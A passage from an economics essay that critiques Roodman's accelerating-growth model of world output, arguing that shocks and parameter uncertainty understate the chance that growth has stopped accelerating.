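More noise would not have fixed this, because shocks move the economy along the curve without changing it. With B at 0.5 and the explosion 28 years away, a shock that destroyed 10% of world output would delay the explosion by only a year and a half, and one that halved output would delay it by less than 12 years. The same acceleration would then resume. Larger shocks therefore spread the dates out around 2047, but they can't represent the possibility that growth has stopped accelerating.

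Including parameter uncertainty doesn't widen the interval much either. The fit treats 12,000 years as one process with one value of B, so the long record makes B look well known. If the relation changed in the late 20th century, the earlier data describe a process that no longer operates, and using more of them narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Roodman noted that infinite output contradicts physics, and he read the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could also collapse. An explosion is close to certain in his simulations, however large the shocks, but someone who wants a probability has to consider other models too. If she gives the accelerating model a weight of 30% and steady growth 70%, the chance of an explosion by any date is at most 30%.
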